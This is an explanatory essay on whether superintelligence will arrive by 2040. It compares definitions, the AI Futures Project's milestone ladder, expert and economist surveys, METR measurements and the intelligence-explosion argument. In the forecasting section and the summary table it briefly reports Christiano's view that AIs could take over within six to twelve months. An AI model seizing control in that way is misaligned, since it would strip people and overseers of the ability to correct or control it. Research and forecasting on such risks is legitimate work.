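# Superintelligence by 2040: the case for expecting it, the economists' doubts, and what probability is defensible

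## What "superintelligence by 2040" means and how it could be tested

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Some AI researchers and forecasters expect ordinary, continued progress to produce one by the end of 2040, while many economists think that unlikely. Much of the disagreement is over evidence about computers, laboratories and economic growth, but some of it arises because people use the same term for machines of very different ability and attach the same date to different events.

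In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress speeds further progress, is now called recursive self-improvement.

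The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person could, they do worse than one brain at many others. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest", quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*. That wording excludes chess programs and other systems that beat people in only one domain.

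"Superintelligence" now has a second meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term covers exactly what the old one covered in statute, so a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot.

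### Singularitarians and the "default" outcome

Good's argument grew into what philosophers call the singularity hypothesis. As Thorstad (2022) describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through self-improvement, the growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will last long enough to cause a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad lists Good, Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among its defenders. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in their books. Thorstad finds the growth assumptions implausible. But the hypothesis claims more than superintelligence by 2040 requires, because machines could surpass the best humans by then through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion.

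When singularitarians call superintelligence the "default" outcome, they mean that it will arrive if AI development continues without a deliberate halt or a catastrophe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) offers a weakly held guess that superintelligence is most likely one to three decades away "absent strong action or disaster". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They then call for an industry-wide pause, which would make that assumption false. The probability of superintelligence under these conditions can therefore be much higher than the probability that it will actually arrive.

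### The ladder from AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, is the lowest of these milestones and the most loosely defined. Each forecaster sets a different threshold. Nielsen requires a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as an intelligent person. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, has largely dropped the term in favor of narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that shows why. The median date for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. The median for the full automation of all human occupations, which to a casual reader looks like nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later.

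The group's next milestones concern AI research. An automated coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and colleagues say a company has a SAR when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Such a system might still be mediocre at law or medicine.

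Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) removes that limit, since it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, a system placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them at a time using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

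Superintelligence sits above this, and the group defines the distance with some care. Place a person or a machine on a scale of standard deviations, according to how rare that level of skill would be in the human population that trains for the task. The median professional sits at zero. A superintelligence must then be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median:

s(superintelligence) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

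If the best human is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, the threshold is about 9.3 standard deviations. On a normal curve that is one person in roughly 10²⁰, so no human population would ever produce such a person. Among the other proposals that Thorstad collects, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require general intelligence at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Checking either of these would require a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. The AI Futures Project's definition at least refers to work that people do and can grade.

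A forecast for one rung cannot be used as a forecast for the next. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes self-improvement stalls until much more computing power becomes available. Popular usage does not keep the rungs separate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, by which he means a system that can automate AI research (SAR on the ladder) or perhaps do all digital tasks (TED-AI).

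### The three feats

A more demanding test of superintelligence is whether a machine could cure aging, enable atomically precise manufacturing and resolve philosophical disputes. Most survey definitions require a machine to match or beat humans at work that humans already do, but nobody has done any of these three things. No desk job requires achieving them, so a TED-AI could take over every desk job in the country without achieving any of them.

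Singularitarians expect superintelligence to lead to technological feats. Bostrom argued in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people are, and could quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies. This argument could fail if a feat isn't theoretically possible, or if intelligence isn't the scarce input. Nielsen reports the view that an "army of super-Einsteins" might help surprisingly little, since science depends on facts about the world that someone has to observe, some of them over long periods. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, and new ones to replace them.

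Each feat needs a standard of success that a judge could apply.

**Curing aging** means stopping the steep rise in adults' yearly risk of death as they get older, and giving old patients roughly the health and death rates of young adults. The cure could be one treatment or a set of treatments repeated as needed. Accidents and infections would still kill people. A drug that adds five healthy years would not count, nor would a cure for cancer that leaves the heart and brain to age as usual.

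**Enabling atomically precise manufacturing.** Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects under programmed control, with every atom bonded where the design specifies. Success is a general-purpose system that turns a range of designs into products large enough to handle, at a useful speed and cost, and that can make the main parts of other systems like itself. Laboratories can already move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, and chemists make precise molecules by the ton, but neither method can control the placement of every atom in a large object.

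**Resolving philosophical disputes.** This is the hardest criterion to define. Under a reasonable standard, judges would choose a list of long-running disputes in advance, such as those over free will, consciousness and the basis of ethics. For most of these disputes, specialists from the opposing sides would have to examine the machine's arguments independently and accept that they settle the question or expose a confusion in it. Because a sufficiently persuasive machine could talk philosophers into a mistake, the judges should also have it argue for the rival answers. If it wins those arguments just as easily, it has shown rhetorical skill but has not resolved the dispute.

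The feats are an imperfect test of superintelligence. A narrow system trained on biology might cure aging without being good at anything else, and a true superintelligence might fail at philosophy because some disputes have no resolution. Requiring all three feats helps rule out narrow systems, since one is unlikely to manage medicine, engineering and philosophy at once. But a superintelligence could still fail on philosophy, and the combined claim is harder to satisfy than any of its parts.

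### Capability, demonstration and use

"Machines will be able to do this by 2040" has at least three readings. On the capability reading, a machine exists by the end of 2040 that could deliver the feats, given time. On the demonstration reading, the feats have been achieved by then, so old patients have the death rates of the young, a factory is working, and a set of disputes is closed. On the use reading, the results have also spread, so ordinary clinics offer the treatment and ordinary firms own the factories. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the date when a system with given capabilities exists from the date when it affects the physical world.

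The gaps between these dates vary by feat. Specialists could start checking a philosophical argument the same day, without a laboratory, but testing a treatment for aging means waiting to see whether patients stay young. Wide use also requires diffusion, the spread of a technology from its invention to general adoption, which regulation, construction and customers' reluctance can slow. Growth and productivity figures mainly reflect use. An economist who doubts that AI will transform output by 2040 and a singularitarian who expects a superintelligence by then may therefore both be right, provided that the economist's doubt is only about use.

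Capability is the main reading here because it is closest to what singularitarians claim. It needs two limits. The first is a deadline on "given time", since without one the human race would already pass the test if it will eventually cure aging. Twenty years, with the funding and laboratories of a large national program, is a workable limit because it allows for slow experiments but is short enough that success would be remarkable. The second is that the machine, in as many copies as its owners can run, must do the work itself. Otherwise a SAR would qualify if it could build a successor that builds a successor that cures aging, and the result would depend on how much one believes in recursive self-improvement.

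Capability is also the hardest reading to verify. At the start of 2041, nobody will be able to check directly whether a machine could cure aging by 2060. A judge would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the machine had restored old mice to youth, whether devices built to its designs behaved as it predicted, and whether it had settled smaller questions whose answers people could check. Success would raise confidence considerably but wouldn't prove the capability. Failure would also be ambiguous, since the owners might have kept their best system private or set it to other work. Surveys tend to ask about tasks and jobs partly because people can eventually score the answers.

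### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when an event will happen is a curve of cumulative probability, which gives the chance for each year that the event has happened by then. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Readers can't infer much about 2040 from the median alone, because two forecasters may both have a median of 2045 while one gives 45% by 2040 and the other 10%.

These curves usually have a long right-hand tail. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Lifland put the 10% point of his timeline at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90% point at 2085, though he has since revised the timeline. Someone with that curve can expect the event soon and still think a wait of several decades quite possible. Answers also depend on how the question is framed. According to the same post, respondents to the 2023 survey gave very different answers when asked for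 the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

A forecast may also depend on conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2040 a 60% chance if nobody slows AI down and no disaster intervenes. She also thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown or a disaster, and in that case she gives superintelligence by 2040 only a 20% chance. Her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 50%. A median can be conditional too. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a median date of 2045 if it does, then the probability that it arrives by 2045 is half of 70%, or 35%.

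An invented example shows how far apart an AGI forecast and a forecast for the three feats can be. A forecaster has a median of 2035 for AGI, and her curve reaches 65% by the end of 2040. If AGI does arrive by then, she gives an even chance that superintelligence follows before the deadline, because on her central guess only five years remain and she suspects that computing power will hold back self-improvement. If superintelligence arrives in time, she gives another even chance that it could perform all three feats, since one of them may be impossible or may need more than twenty years of experiments. Her probability on the capability reading is

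0.65 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. (The sum leaves out the small chance that a collection of narrower systems could do all three.) She expects AGI within a decade and gives the feats less than one chance in five, and she has not contradicted herself. A colleague with the same curve for AGI, who trusts self-improvement more and puts the last two factors at 85% and 80%, gets 44%. If the first forecaster also thinks that a capable machine would have only a one-in-ten chance of finishing all three jobs by the end of 2040, her figure on the demonstration reading is under 2%.

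## What forecasters, AI researchers and economists estimate

The main expert surveys and most individual forecasts cover lesser milestones, not whether machines could perform all three feats by 2040. The dates given for these milestones range from 2025 to the next century.

### AI researchers and laboratory leaders

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date by which machines could do every task better than people was 2047, but the median date by which they could do every occupation was 2116. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow diffusion cannot explain the 69-year gap. There is no logical reason for it either, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. Perhaps respondents pictured short, separate exercises when asked about tasks, and something like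 a surgeon's whole working week when asked about occupations. The 2047 date implies a chance of somewhat under 50% by 2040 and the 2116 date implies a much smaller one, so quoting only the first leaves out part of what respondents estimated.

Company leaders give earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, from late 2025, collects several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same year that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030. All three run companies that raise money on the prospect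 of such AI. Other executives disagree with them. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd".

### Individual forecasts and the revisions of November 2026

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that there was about a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He considered a singularity comparable to the world economy doubling every year or two, so his estimates were for an upheaval, not just the invention of a clever machine.

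In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives an even chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow AGI within four years. He gives a "Bostromian superintelligence", which could advance technology by a subjective century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories, a 25% chance of following within two years, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

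A machine of that last kind should be able to achieve at least the two technological feats. Alexander gives no probability for it by 2040, but his percentiles allow an estimate. Linear interpolation between them gives about a 64% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. The chance of Bostromian superintelligence by then is about 28% if the wait after AGI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and about 43% if the earliest AGI dates always go with the shortest waits. His most likely scenario has this superintelligence arriving in the late 2030s, which is consistent with these estimates because the most likely of many scenarios can still have less than an even chance.

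In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after a report from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only an even chance before 2029.

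The group's own model badly failed to predict the METR estimate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. The group lists possible reasons for the error but hasn't settled on one. Since one report moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back.

Mowshowitz, writing on 18 November, agrees with the direction of the change but puts a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He reports that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close, that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and that development should pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's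 new view is hard to reconcile with 15% by 2030, so he has clearly shortened his timeline. It is unclear by how much, because saying a takeover could happen within a year is different from giving a probability for a singularity.

### Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked the same people about future AI and its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

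Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or days, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

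An ability counts only if AI can deliver it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today, but it need not be in use yet. The rapid scenario comes closest to superintelligence, though the two differ. A machine could beat people at most tasks without being much better than the best humans at virtually every task, and a superintelligence could exist without robots.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | US growth 2045–49, all things considered | US growth 2045–49 after rapid progress |
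|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% | 62%, including rapid | Middle half of answers: 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The scenario figures are average probabilities unless marked, and the growth figures are median forecasts of the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP). All things considered, every group expects growth of 2.4% or 2.5% for 2025–29, about the recent rate. If AI progress is rapid, the medians for those years rise to 3.3% among economists, 3.5% among the public and 3.7% in the other two groups. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the study's charts show that slow progress brings essentially no extra growth and moderate progress adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year over the next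 five years.

The last column of the table is the most surprising. Since the rapid scenario describes 2030, the median economist is forecasting 3.5% growth for a country that has already had machines better than people at most tasks for 15 years or more. The economists are uncertain, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%, while the AI experts' interval runs from 2.3% to 9.3%. But no group's median is close to explosive growth of 30% a year. The economists do expect rapid progress to change working life, with the share of adults in the labor force falling from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050.

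### The "best matching" dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study of the same title, reports that economists give a 14% chance that the rapid-progress scenario will "most closely match" the world in 2030. There are only three scenarios, so the 14% includes worlds that fall short of the rapid description but are closer to it than to the moderate one.

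Critics raised this point about the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. On similar scenarios for 2030, LEAP's experts gave an average of 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. Gizmodo reported the 23% as the chance that the technology leaders' timeline would come true. The Institute's own report had also left out the qualifier in places, and one of its researchers agreed to restore it after a reader objected online.

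A worse problem came up in the same discussion. LEAP had asked its experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose each scenario when 2030 came. An expert who was certain that progress would end up midway between moderate and rapid would expect the panel to split, and would answer 50% for each. An expert who expected the panel to be unanimous but had no idea which of the two it would choose would also answer 50% for each. The answers therefore don't show how uncertain the experts were about what AI will be able to do. LEAP's 23% isn't quite a probability, although it does suggest that most of the panel thought rapid progress by 2030 unlikely. Karger and colleagues kept the idea of an expert panel choosing the best match but asked for the probability of each scenario, which is easier to interpret.

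News reports add further errors. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress, but 61% is the average probability that economists gave. If every economist had given 61%, all of them would have thought such progress more likely than not. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Institute found that about 80% of each group expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. That result would be important, but EconoTimes may also have mistaken an average probability for a share of people, so the figure deserves little weight without the Institute's own account.

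### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Sample | Date | Milestone | Conditions | Median year or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, cited by Karger and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047, so under 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, occupations question | Same survey | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | Same | 2116 |
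| LEAP, reported by Gizmodo | Expert panel | Late 2025 | Rapid scenario best matches 2030 | None stated | 23% |
| Karger and colleagues | 69 economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | Rapid scenario best matches 2030 | None | 14% |
| Karger and colleagues | 38 superforecasters | Same | Same | None | 12.6% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Six authors | 10 November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 |
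| Mowshowitz | One person | 18 November 2026 | SAR | None stated for 2027 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | One person | June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 2034; about 64% by 2040 |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | One person | June 2026 | A century of technology in one year | AI controls labs and factories | Implied 28–43% by 2040 |
| Christiano | One person | 2022 | Singularity | None stated | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
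| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | One person | November 2026 | AI takeover | Progress continues at its present pace | Possible within 6–12 months |
| Patel, reported by Mowshowitz | One person | November 2026 | Superintelligence | None stated | By 2030 |
| Amodei, reported by Gizmodo | One person | Early 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | None stated | 2026 or 2027 |
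| Altman, reported by Gizmodo | One person | 2025 | AGI | None stated | "Probably" by January 2029 |
| Musk, reported by Gizmodo | One person | Late 2024 | Smarter than all humans combined | None stated | "100%" by 2030 |

Only Christiano explicitly gave a probability for 2040, in a 2022 guess he has since abandoned. Averaging the last column would make no sense because its figures refer to different kinds of milestone. A SAR could take over AI research in 2027 and still be unable to work in a kitchen, whereas the rapid scenario includes robots that work in any home. So even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an expert who gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance might not be far wrong.

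The dates of the answers matter almost as much. Karger and colleagues closed their survey about eight months before the METR report, and nobody knows what those economists would say now. The choice of statistic also matters. The economists' median probability of rapid progress is 10%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raises the average to 14%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 6.7% to 20%.

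The results also depend on who chose to answer. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3%, finished the survey. That count includes people the researchers later removed for not meeting their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Only two of the 69 came from the study's category of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, though the Forecasting Research Institute calls the group "leading economists". Weighting the answers by experience and continent changed the results little, but it cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a working day answering questions about AI. It is hard to guess which way that shifts the estimates.

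Other forecasts come from more self-selected groups. Anyone can register on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and choose which questions to answer, so its AI forecasts come mainly from people who already follow the subject. People who publish personal timelines usually believe the matter is urgent, since those who expect little before 2080 have less reason to write quarterly updates. Their forecasts also draw on one another and on the same evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines, and Mowshowitz presents new predictions from Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to the same METR report. If METR has overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, several of the most alarming forecasts in the table are wrong for the same reason.

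### Disagreement about arrival and about consequences

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes disagreement about AGI's arrival from disagreement about its diffusion. According to the review, economic skeptics differ in their views of the technology but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, with and without rapid progress, and split the variation in the forecasts between how likely people thought rapid progress was and what effects they expected it to have. Among economists, differing views about the effects accounted for more of the long-run disagreement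 than differing views about the likelihood of rapid progress.

Economists' disagreements about how likely rapid AI progress is can hardly affect their growth forecasts as long as they think such progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The published medians are 3.5% growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress, 2.5% growth all things considered, and a 14% chance of rapid progress. By a rough calculation, these imply growth of about 2.3% without rapid progress. An economist who raised her probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would move from the skeptical quarter of the sample to the bullish quarter, but would add only about 0.15 percentage points to her growth forecast.

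The test is less reliable if respondents understood the scenarios differently. Two people who imagine very different machines when they read the rapid scenario will seem to disagree about economics when they really disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues assume that respondents understood the scenarios in much the same way, and the written explanations give that some support. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists also gave mathematically inconsistent answers.

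The result also covers only the people in the study, and they barely differ on arrival. Economists give a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and AI experts give 62%. The two groups disagree more about growth after rapid progress, with economists giving a median of 3.5% for 2045–49 and AI experts 5.3%. Both groups differ widely on arrival from Lifland and colleagues, who expect a machine that can take over AI research in 2027. Cunningham may well be right about that wider debate.

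Other economists accept most of what technologists forecast about AI's capabilities but reject their forecasts of economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say they are extremely bullish on AI and think the predicted explosion in capabilities is already under way. Yet they call growth above 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They contrast this with Amodei's 10–15%, the 30% or more that Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and the advice of the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. According to EconoTimes, Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, though he called the prospect outlandish.

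Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the camps disagree about arrival less over technical facts than over the history of technology, such as whether exponential trends usually continue and how far ahead anyone can predict. That fits the LEAP expert who wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years", a belief about societies that almost no new benchmark result would change. It fits the events of November 2026 less well, because several forecasters changed their forecasts within weeks of one measurement from inside one company.

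An economist's growth forecast is therefore very weak evidence of whether she expects superintelligence. If the median economist in the study became certain that AI would surpass humans at most tasks by 2030, her growth forecast for 2045–49 would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%.

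## The case that superintelligence by 2040 is the default outcome

The case for expecting superintelligence by 2040 makes little use of growth statistics. It rests on measurements of AI systems and of the resources that companies put into them. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up the view in three claims. AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. With the 2040 deadline and the three feats added, the argument has five premises:

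1. AI systems improve predictably as developers apply more computing power and better algorithms.
2. If this continues, AI will match the best human researchers well before 2040.
3. Nothing makes human ability a ceiling, so AI will keep improving after it gets there.
4. Many fast copies of such an AI, working partly on AI itself, will take it far beyond the best humans.
5. That leaves enough time for the three feats.

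If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Singularitarians can reply that steady progress might be enough to reach superintelligence by 2040 without the self-improvement in premise 4.

### The evidence for each premise and who disputes it

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, collects the figures behind premise 1. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. Together, these trends raise "effective compute" more than tenfold a year. Training GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as training GPT-2, released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but nonsensical text, while GPT-4 could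 answer hard questions about science and law.

The same paper predicts that this growth will slow. Training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electrical power, probably well before 2035, and better algorithms might add a factor of 1,000. Together these would multiply to ten million, or about fivefold a year for ten years. That is a bigger jump than from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but nearly all of it would happen by 2035, so premise 1 is better support for a decade of fast progress than for steady progress to 2040. Anyone who expects money, electricity or training data to run short sooner would reject this premise.

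Most technical critics of language models attack premise 2. They accept that scores are rising but doubt that the trend leads to human-level research.

Premise 3 has fewer opponents. Evolution had to build a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and a data center has neither limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. A modest improvement in a mind can therefore greatly increase its output. The premise looks weakest in philosophy. An AI that learns from people's judgments of its arguments may have no way to become better than its judges, which is partly what the dispute over machine philosophy is about.

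For premise 4, the paper estimates how fast the number of AI workers could grow. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times, so companies can run 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI research effort equaled that of all human researchers, it would be about 25 times as large a year later. The dispute over whether AI research will speed itself up concerns this premise, and so does the economists' argument that a million extra researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same experiment.

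Under premise 5, this extra research effort would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The paper predicts uneven gains, with the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. By that reasoning, philosophy should speed up most and the cure for aging least. The disputes over aging, atomically precise manufacturing and philosophy all concern premise 5, whose meaning also depends on how the deadline is read. A machine that arrives in 2039 would still have twenty years to work on the capability reading, but only one year on the demonstration reading. To have about a decade on the demonstration reading, a superintelligence would need to arrive by about 2030.

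### From brain speed to biological anchors

Forecasters have tried to turn premise 2 into a date in several ways. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, mainly because computer hardware was steadily improving. Others compared the hardware with the brain. As the AI Futures Project recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same approach in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this record is surprisingly good compared with what most people expected at the time. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and it is too early to judge the predictions for the late 2020s.

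In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities, rather than just to run one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains her "biological anchors" method. Cotra chose five biologically inspired guesses at the requirement, gave each a weight, and calculated when effective compute would reach it. In simplified form,

years until AGI = log(R / C) / log(g)

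where R is the effective compute that AGI requires, C is the amount in the largest training run so far, and g is the factor by which it grows each year. Suppose R is a billion times C. At fivefold growth the wait is 13 years, at tenfold growth nine, and at thirtyfold growth six. A tenfold error in R, on the other hand, changes the date by only one year if growth is tenfold. The method can therefore survive a poor guess about the brain much better than a poor guess about growth.

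Cotra's median was about 2050, which now looks too late even to most people who share her assumptions. The main problem seems to have been g. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added AI's contribution to AI research and gave a median in the early 2040s, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer figures. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

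Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. She now works at METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters, because she also says the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

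A cruder method extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but admits there is something silly about it, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

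Since 2025 many forecasters have switched from comparing AI with the brain to directly measuring what AI systems can do. The best-known measurement comes from METR, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

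Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, OpenAI's o1 40 minutes, GPT-5 three hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 12 hours. Williams reports that this task length, or horizon, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

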